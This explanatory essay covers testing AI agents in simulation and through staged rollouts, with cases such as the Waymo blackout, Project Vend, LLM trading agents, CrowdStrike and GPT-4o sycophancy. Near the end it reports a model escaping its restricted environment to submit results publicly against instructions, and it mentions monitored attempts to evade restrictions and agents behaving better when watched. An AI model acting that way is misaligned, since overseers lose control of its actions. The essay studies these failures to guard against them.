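The safety factor in this case divided the dose, whereas an agent developer's factor multiplies a measured harm rate. A factor of 16,000 would have worked, since it reduces 16 to Sims's starting dose of 0.001. But no one could have known from the monkeys' results to use 16,000 rather than 160.

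The refund shop could make the same mistake if its simulated customers can only type, while real ones can also upload photographs of receipts. Raising the share of simulated fraudsters from 1% to 20% would produce many more typed lies but no forged receipts. The shop needs simulated customers who upload forged receipts, and it can work that out now, without six years of research.

### One cautious rule in hundreds of cars

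A test of one agent can also miss what happens when many copies meet the same problem at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car could also ask a remote worker to confirm it was safe to proceed, and would wait for the answer.

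The cars handled most junctions well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that there were no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, answers took longer, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

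An invented example shows how a rule that is safe for one car can stop most of a fleet. Suppose 20 remote workers serve 800 cars and need one minute per request. If each car asks for help once per hour of driving, the workers receive about 13 requests a minute and can keep up. In a blackout, each car asks after every 10 minutes of driving. The workers can answer only 20 requests a minute, so they take 40 minutes to get through all 800 cars. Each car then spends 10 minutes driving, 29 minutes waiting and 1 minute being helped, so about 580 cars are waiting in the road at any moment.

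With 200 cars instead of 800, the workers would have kept up even in the blackout, apart from short waits when several cars sent requests at once. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages.

A simulator that tests one car at a time would miss this failure, however many dark traffic signals it included. It would need to put the whole fleet on the same streets with a limited number of remote workers. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had about 70 such workers, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Some of the taxis were blocking others, so clearing one could require moving another first, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have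 failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure".

Waymo described the blackout as a novel challenge. In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's agencies reject the idea that such events are unforeseeable, and their records give them a good argument. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for police and firefighters five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. During the blackout they called 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes.

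This cause could have been imagined well before December, since power cuts are familiar and queues of this kind have been studied for a century. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also now tell its cars that an area has lost power, which reduces the number of requests. Waymo could have made both changes before the blackout if a simulation of the whole fleet had revealed the problem.

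### Fireworks, roadworks and floods

The New York Times' *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes Waymo cars that stalled in San Francisco before the fireworks on 4 July. Several ran out of battery, and tow trucks could not reach them through the traffic, which the stalled cars were making worse. Clearing them took two hours. A simulator that gives every car a full battery and every tow truck an open road cannot reproduce this feedback loop, even if its traffic is very heavy.

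In November, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". Waymo linked the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The next day, several of its cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm, and Waymo paused its San Francisco service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

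These two incidents are poor examples of failures that appear only in live use, because roadworks and floods are ordinary hazards that a simulator can include. An investigation would have to establish what Waymo had simulated before anyone could say whether the causes were absent, present but too mild, or present and ignored. Several cars failing in one storm are also weaker evidence than the same number failing on different days, because the failures share a cause. A developer who treats them as independent will overestimate how precisely it knows the failure rate.

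### Customers who learn how to bargain

People can also change their behaviour once they have met an agent. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. Andon Labs had already built a simulation of the job, Vending-Bench, in which an agent orders stock for a vending machine and sets the prices. A formula calculates sales from factors including price, weather and the day of the week. In the original tests, an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned $500 into about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried the task ended with $844.

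The real shop lost money. Anthropic's staff could write to the agent, and they soon persuaded it to give them discount codes. They used those codes to argue for lower prices on other purchases, and got some goods free, including a tungsten cube. One employee's earlier request for such a cube had led to a series of orders for metal objects, which the agent sold for less than it had paid. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, the agent announced it would end the discounts, but resumed them within days.

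Making Vending-Bench harsher by cutting demand or raising suppliers' prices would not have revealed that the agent gave discounts too readily, because the simulated customers were a formula and could not ask for discounts. But haggling was foreseeable, and other simulators, such as τ-bench, already had customers who talked, so Andon Labs could have added bargaining customers before the shop opened. The second version of Vending-Bench, released later in 2025, includes suppliers who try to exploit the agent and customers who demand refunds, partly because of what had happened in Andon Labs' real shops.

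Some of the shop's losses can be explained without live use, since an agent can also sell goods below cost in a simulation. The customers were also unusual because they worked for an AI company and enjoyed testing the agent's limits. Ordinary shoppers might have pushed it less, though professional fraudsters would push it harder.

Customers who learn from one another are harder to simulate, because most simulators start every conversation afresh. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the refund shop's customers happens on a wording that makes the agent pay a false claim. With independent simulated customers, this adds 0.01 percentage points to the harm rate. In live use, the first customer to succeed might post the wording online, and a week later 200 requests in 10,000 might contain it, adding up to 2 percentage points. The shop would have needed a safety factor of 200 to allow for that, and it could not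 have derived that factor from simulations of separate conversations.

The shop could let its simulated fraudsters read transcripts of earlier successful frauds and try again. This would show how quickly a trick can spread among LLMs that share everything. How fast it spreads among people depends on how many are looking for tricks and where they talk, which the shop can only estimate from past frauds.

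### Trading agents that move the market

An agent's own actions can make historical data unreliable for predicting its live performance. A backtest uses prices from a period when the agent was not trading. That is reasonable for one small trader, but not if thousands of similar agents buy the same asset.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on two groups of trading agents. In the first, 3,505 accounts, all using the same LLM, traded users' real money for 21 days in a market of 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies created largely as jokes). On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same coin within an hour, at a peak rate of 441 purchases a minute. There were also 3,878 sell cascades, defined as at least ten accounts selling within ten minutes. The agents' holdings became more alike over the three weeks.

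A simple model of an automated exchange shows why such a rush matters. Some exchanges hold two currencies and set the price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose one holds 100 units of ether, a widely used cryptocurrency, and 100,000 coins, so a coin initially costs 0.001 ether. Ignoring fees, an agent that pays 1 ether receives

100,000 − (100 × 100,000)/101 ≈ 990 coins,

only 1% fewer than at the starting price. But if 100 agents each pay 1 ether in turn, the exchange ends up with 200 ether and 50,000 coins. The last agent receives 251 coins. If they all then sell in the order in which they bought, the first gets back almost 3.9 ether and the last about 0.25.

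A backtest at recorded prices would have given each agent 1,000 coins. Making the recorded market more volatile would not correct this, because the agents' orders still wouldn't affect prices. A developer could subtract a cost for each trade, but the right cost depends on how many other agents are buying, which the developer may not know before release.

Barton and colleagues' figures do not show how much the agents lost in this way. The median account ended with about half its money, but each trade also carried a 2.3% fee, and the contest periodically eliminated the weakest coin. The rush also does not prove that the agents copied one another, since identical models may have reacted the same way to the same information. In most five-minute periods when the agents traded, some bought while others sold, which would have offset part of their effect on prices.

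The second group traded from June to August 2026, mostly with imaginary money at live prices. The software filled the imaginary orders at the current price, ignoring any effect that real orders would have had on the market. The agents faced new prices that no model could have memorised, which removes one fault of backtests, but the test still left out price impact. Another three months of such trading, or a much more volatile market, would not have added it. A test that uses live prices can therefore be unable to reveal a failure that appears only in live use.

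Other live records add little on this point. Ren and colleagues describe Alpha Arena, in which six leading models traded cryptocurrency contracts with real money and most of them lost. According to Barton and colleagues, each model had $10,000, which is probably too little to move a large market, so the losses more likely came from bad decisions. Ren and colleagues also found that researchers have almost never measured how LLM agents' orders move prices, and that no study they reviewed applied the standard measures of herding to live agents.

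Simulations give conflicting results on how much agents herd. In one simulated market, agents with similar instructions behaved in correlated ways, while in Federal Reserve experiments, LLM agents herded less than people. Ren and colleagues also describe a study in which LLMs' readings of news headlines predicted the next day's share prices, but less well as LLM use grew. The decline would be expected if traders with the same tool were competing away its profits, though markets may have changed for other reasons.

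Price impact was foreseeable, since professional traders routinely estimate it. A developer could include it by simulating an exchange that responds to orders and running hundreds of copies of the agent on it. The developer would still be uncertain how many similar agents other firms will run.

### Losses that a harsher simulation would have found

Many of the problems in Barton and colleagues' second group did not depend on the market's reaction. The agents typically borrowed to hold positions worth five times their stake, in both calm and volatile markets. The platform forcibly closed 0.7% of positions opened in the calmest conditions and 4.3% of those opened in the most volatile. A simulation with larger price swings would have quickly exposed this problem.

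The forced closures were also concentrated in one combination of user settings. Agents told to follow price trends and trade as often as possible held about 11% of the positions but accounted for 62% of the closures. None of the 411 positions held by trend-following agents on lower frequency settings were forcibly closed. A developer who tested only the default settings might have missed the problem, but any test that covered the combinations could have found the cause.

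Another fault depended on time. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. However harsh it is, a simulator cannot reproduce this fault if it clears the agent's memory after each task. Preserving the memory for several simulated weeks makes this possible but requires longer runs.

### Asking what the simulator holds fixed

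A developer can look for causes of failure that the simulator lacks by listing what never changes in it. The refund shop's list might include the number of agents running at once, the customers' knowledge of earlier conversations, the agent's memory and the number of clerks available to help. The shop can then consider what would happen if each of these changed, and add the change to the simulator where practical.

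San Francisco's agencies proposed something similar for driverless taxis. They want companies to write emergency plans and test them with the city in tabletop exercises, where staff talk through an imagined disaster. Where necessary, companies would also rehearse the plans on the road. The requirements would grow with the size of the fleet. These exercises don't measure how often harm occurs, but they are inexpensive, and people from the fire service may think of causes that software engineers do not.

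The shop could start by examining its own safeguards. Suppose a clerk must approve every refund after an account's first of the day. Normally 100 of the shop's 10,000 daily requests need approval, and the clerks can handle 400. If a manufacturer recalls a popular toy and customers return several at a time, 1,000 requests a day might need approval. The backlog would then grow by 600 a day, even if the agent made no mistakes and every customer was honest. Like Waymo's confirmation requests, the approval rule fails when too many cases need it at once.

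## Staged rollouts after the simulated test

A developer is unlikely to think of everything a simulator holds fixed. A staged rollout lets the remaining causes of failure appear while few customers are exposed to them. The agent first gets a small share of live tasks, and that share grows only while its results stay acceptable. For the refund shop, the stages might look like this.

| Stage | What the agent does | Causes of failure it can expose | Causes it leaves out |
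|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Proposes refunds on live requests while clerks make the decisions | Real messages, photographs and order histories that the simulator lacks | Customers' reactions to the agent, and the effects of its payments |
| Small first release | Handles 1% of requests | Haggling, odd replies from the real payment system, memory that builds up over weeks | Overloaded clerks, tricks that spread among customers |
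| Widening | Handles 5%, then 25%, then all | Shared limits, and copies of the agent that affect one another | Events that do not happen during a stage |

Automatic rollback applies from the first release. If the harm rate crosses a limit, software returns the work to the previous version or to the clerks.

### What shadow running can measure

Wrong proposals do no harm in a shadow run because they are not carried out. With 10,000 requests a day, the shop could collect 3,000 proposals in under eight hours, but scoring them takes longer. The clerks probably make more wrong payments than the agent would, so when the two disagree, the clerk is more likely to be wrong. A second clerk therefore has to settle each disagreement. The second clerk also has to check a sample of the agreements, because a good forged receipt may fool both the agent and the first clerk.

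In shadow running, the agent's messages never reach the customer. If the agent would have asked for a photograph but the clerk did not, nobody learns what the customer would have sent. Shadow running therefore tests the agent one step at a time, like OpenAI's replayed conversations, and cannot show how it would respond to a customer who haggles with it.

### Why widening has to be gradual

Some failures depend on how many copies of the agent are running. In the earlier example of driverless cars in a blackout, the remote workers could keep up with 200 cars, but with 800 cars, about 580 were waiting at any moment. With 400 cars, about 180 would be waiting. A company that doubled its fleet from 200 to 400 and then paused would see the problem at less than a third of its eventual size, but only if a blackout happened during the pause or the company simulated one by switching the cars to their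 blackout rule on an ordinary day.

### How many clean tasks are enough

If an agent's harm rate is *p* and its tasks are independent, the probability that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability falls to 5% at *n* ≈ 3/*p*, because ln 20 ≈ 3. An agent that completes *n* tasks without a failure therefore has a harm rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure.

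This rule is good at stopping bad agents. One with a true rate of 0.2% has about a 0.25% chance of a clean run that long. But the rule would also block an agent with a rate of 0.04%, well within the limit, 70% of the time. The shop can block fewer good agents by allowing some failures over a longer run. In every row of the next table, an agent with a rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing.

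| Wrong payments allowed | Live tasks needed | Chance that an agent with a 0.04% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 43% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 54% |
| 4 | 9,200 | 69% |
| 6 | 11,800 | 80% |

The shop has to pick one row beforehand. If it tried each row in turn and widened the release at the first row the agent satisfied, an agent with a rate of exactly 0.1% would pass about 13% of the time.

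### Netflix's tests for continuous checking

Netflix developers run canary tests, in which a small random group of users gets a new version of the app and is compared with a second group using the old version. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that developers hoping to catch faults early kept rerunning statistical tests designed for a single use. The researchers simulated 100 comparisons between identical versions and applied two standard tests after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Each test should have given a false alarm in about 5 of the 100 comparisons, but one did so in 64 and the other in 57. A sequential test, which stays valid however often the data are checked, gave no false alarms.

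The sequential test compares whole distributions. For the delay between pressing play and seeing the film, it estimates what share of plays start within each possible time, and puts a band of uncertainty around that curve for each group. With *n* observations and an allowed error of *α*, the band extends above and below the curve by

*ε* = 0.85√[(ln ln(e*n*) + 0.8 ln(1612/*α*))/*n*].

The true curve stays inside the band throughout the test with probability at least 1 − *α*. Netflix rejects the new version once the two bands separate in the harmful direction. It can also stop and accept the new version once the bands rule out a difference as large as the developer's tolerance, so the test of a harmless release does not run indefinitely. Comparing only the average delay would be simpler, but it could miss a fault that makes rare, very long delays more common.

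In one canary test, the method detected slower starts after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped films from playing on several kinds of device, and the method detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues say the older approach would have taken at least 30 minutes.

The refund shop cannot use this method directly because the band is too wide. At 10,000 observations and 95% confidence, it extends 2.8 percentage points on either side of the curve. That is about twice as wide as a band for looking at the data only once, and 28 times the shop's limit of 0.1%. Rare harms need a test designed for counts, such as the sequential tests Lindon and Malek developed for counts of events like software errors. Some versions of these tests allow the rate to change during the test.

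An older method from the statistician Abraham Wald illustrates the idea. The shop keeps a score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 0.9996/0.999 after each correct task and by 0.0004/0.001, or 0.4, after each wrong payment. Each factor is the probability of that result at a harm rate of 0.04% divided by its probability at a rate of 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.1% or more, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the shop can check the score after every task and widen the release when it reaches 20.

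To pass, the agent needs about 5,000 clean tasks, plus about 1,530 more for each wrong payment. An agent with a wrong-payment rate of 0.04% would pass after 12,800 tasks on average. An agent with a rate of 0.08% might never pass, even though that rate is within the limit, so the shop also needs to set a maximum length for the test and decide what happens if the agent reaches it without passing.

A second score triggers the rollback if it reaches 20. It doubles after each wrong payment and falls by about 0.1% after each correct task. The score measures how much better a wrong-payment rate of 0.2% fits the results than the limit of 0.1%. It reaches 20 if the agent makes five wrong payments in the first 470 tasks, or ten in the first 3,900. An agent that fell for a popular trick and paid wrongly on 6% of requests would make its fifth wrong payment after about 83 tasks. If the agent's true rate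 is within the limit, this score has at most a 5% chance of triggering an unnecessary rollback, however long the test runs.

### Sizing the first stage from the simulated result

The simulation helps determine how many live tasks the agent should get at first. If the first stage has *m* tasks, the expected number of wrong payments is *m* times the live harm rate. Suppose the shop will accept two, at a cost of $200. Its simulated rate of 0.04%, multiplied by the safety factor of 3.3 from earlier, is 0.13%, so the first stage can have

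*m* = 2/0.0013 ≈ 1,500 tasks.

At 1% of requests, that takes about 15 days. A worse simulated result would make the first stage smaller, so the simulation is useful even when it is too uncertain to justify a full release.

A limit on expected harm does not limit the worst case. If something missing from the simulator gave the agent a 6% harm rate, 1,500 tasks without a rollback would produce about 90 wrong payments. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) instead limits the probability of a large loss. The developer sets a budget for the whole rollout, allows a small probability *δ* of exceeding it, and divides *δ* among the stages. With *δ* at 5% and five stages, each stage gets about 1%. Before each stage, an algorithm uses the results so far to calculate the largest group that keeps the risk within that stage's allowance. If the budget has run out, the next group has size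 zero.

Their formula counts the difference between the new version's results and the old one's. A simpler version that counts only the agent's wrong payments requires

*mμ* + *z*√(*m*²*σ*₀² + *mμ*) ≤ *B*.

Here *μ* is the expected harm rate, *σ*₀ is the developer's uncertainty about that rate, *B* is the budget, and *z* is 2.33 for a 1% risk. If the shop expects a rate of 0.05%, with an uncertainty of 0.04 percentage points, and sets a budget of five wrong payments, the first stage can have almost 2,700 tasks. Doubling the uncertainty reduces it to about 1,800. A developer who has checked a simulator against past live results can therefore start with a larger first stage than one whose simulator gives the same forecast but has not been checked.

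This formula assumes a normal distribution, which is a rough approximation for such small counts, though Li and colleagues extend the method to other distributions. They also assume that one user's outcome does not depend on who else has the new version, which is false if customers share a trick with each other.

### CrowdStrike's update without stages

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024, it sent out new settings for detecting attacks, and The Hacker News (2024) reports that the update crashed millions of machines worldwide.

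CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had existed since February. A new type of detection rule had 21 fields, but the software supplied values for only 20. In the 12 automated test cases, the 21st field always held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software never tried to read the missing value. One of July's two new rules had a specific entry in that field. An automated validator passed the rule because it was written to expect 21 values. The software then tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed.

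A stress test in March did not reveal the fault. It checked the new type of rule for effects on performance and resource use, among other things, but it used a rule designed to match any value, so the missing value was never read. A more demanding test of the same kind would not have read it either. A single test case with a specific entry in the 21st field would have exposed the fault without a live release.

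CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, but it sent these settings to customers without those stages. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the company relied on the March test, the validator and the success of earlier rules. None of the four earlier rules had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence about it.

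A staged rollout would probably have limited the damage, because machines crashed soon after receiving the file. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of machines and waited an hour, the other 99% would probably not have crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected only machines that had not yet received it. It reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again as of 29 July, ten days after the crash. It has since added a canary stage, followed by successively larger groups, and waits after each step.

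### A small trial that measured the wrong thing

OpenAI ran a small live trial before it updated GPT-4o, which was then a main ChatGPT model, in April 2025, but the update still made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the offline tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and it gave the users' reactions more weight than the experts' doubts.

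A larger trial with the same measures would probably have made the sycophantic model look even safer. OpenAI judged the trial by users' ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the model. Many people like being agreed with, so sycophancy could improve those results. OpenAI had also added user ratings as a training signal, which it thinks contributed to the problem. The refund shop would make a similar mistake if it judged its first release by customer satisfaction, because fraudsters who got refunds would be satisfied too.

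The full rollout ran from 24 to 25 April. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over behaviour such as deception or unreliability even when the user trial looks good. It also planned to add an early test phase for some releases, in which volunteers give direct feedback.

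### What AI developers do in 2026

The large developers now begin rollouts with their own staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out three steps: research in isolated environments, closely monitored internal use, and external release.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident during internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. Staff had told the model to post the results of a programming task only to the company's Slack, but the task's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then submitted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point.

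OpenAI paused access after this and other incidents, built new tests from them, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can stop them. It then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI used this simulation, improved with incidents from the earlier live stage, as the gate for the next one. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the first several weeks.

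Anthropic added a stage before internal use of Claude Mythos Preview. For 24 hours, only a small group could use the model while specialists tested it, according to the April 2026 system card. In one test, which resembled shadow running, the model replayed a week of real prompts that staff had given to coding agents. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use.

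Part of the explanation is that these behaviors are rare. Monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's outputs, and clearly dishonest actions by earlier versions in less than 0.0002%. At 0.0002%, a developer would need about 1.5 million outputs for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Anthropic also says a small test group cannot supply the variety of tasks that the whole staff does. Restricting access makes any small first stage safer but also less informative.

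External releases may start with selected organisations. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that the group of trusted partners included about 200 organisations in June 2026. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same month the US government asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 first to a short list of partners, with officials approving each customer. The aim was to limit misuse, which careful selection of customers helps to do. But trusted partners are less likely than the public to attack or misuse a model, so a low harm rate among them is a poor predictor of the rate after a general release. To predict that rate, a developer needs a random sample of the eventual users.

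### Harm that comes late or needs full scale

A rollback stops further harm but cannot reverse what has already happened. OpenAI quickly closed the model's public submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Rolling back the refund agent would likewise not recover the money it had wrongly paid out, so the first stage should be small enough that the shop could absorb the loss if every payment in it were wrong.

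Every stage is less informative when errors are discovered late. Suppose the shop learns of a wrong payment only when an account holder complains 30 days later. A first stage of 15 days will then show no wrong payments, however many the agent makes. If the shop goes straight to full release and 0.12% of the agent's payments are wrong, the agent will make 12 wrong payments a day, or 360 before the first complaint. Neither of the sequential scores helps, because the shop can't calculate them without knowing which payments were wrong. The shop could have clerks audit a random sample of payments each day, or make each stage longer than the usual delay.

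Attackers can also wait for the full release. With 1% of requests going to the agent at random, a fraudster who has found a trick can use it on about one claim in 100, and each success risks alerting the shop. After full release, the trick works on every claim, so a professional might test it once and come back in a month. An agent that behaves better while closely watched would cause the same problem. The shop therefore has to keep its monitoring and refund limits after the last stage.

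### Gates that obstruct a rollback

A gate meant to stop bad releases can also block their repair. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a gate for code written by AI agents on Zabriskie, an app for discussing live music. Every change needed a file stating its scope and risk, along with proof that the tests had passed. In April 2026, a change that met every requirement left every page in the app blank during a concert. The tests had checked the page while it was loading, but the crash came afterward.

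Restoring the old code in the normal way meant passing the same gate, which would have taken about ten minutes, so Meiklejohn bypassed it and rolled back three releases directly on the hosting service. Applying the gate only to new versions would avoid this delay, since a version that has already passed and worked in live use does not need to be tested again during an emergency. AWS also advises developers to deliberately trigger a rollback when testing the release process, because an untried procedure may not work.

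The refund shop needs people as well as software to roll back the agent. During the first stage, the clerks still handle 99% of requests and can easily take back the rest. A year after full release, the shop may have kept only enough clerks for 400 requests a day. If it then withdrew the agent without an earlier version to fall back on, 9,600 customers a day would get no answer.
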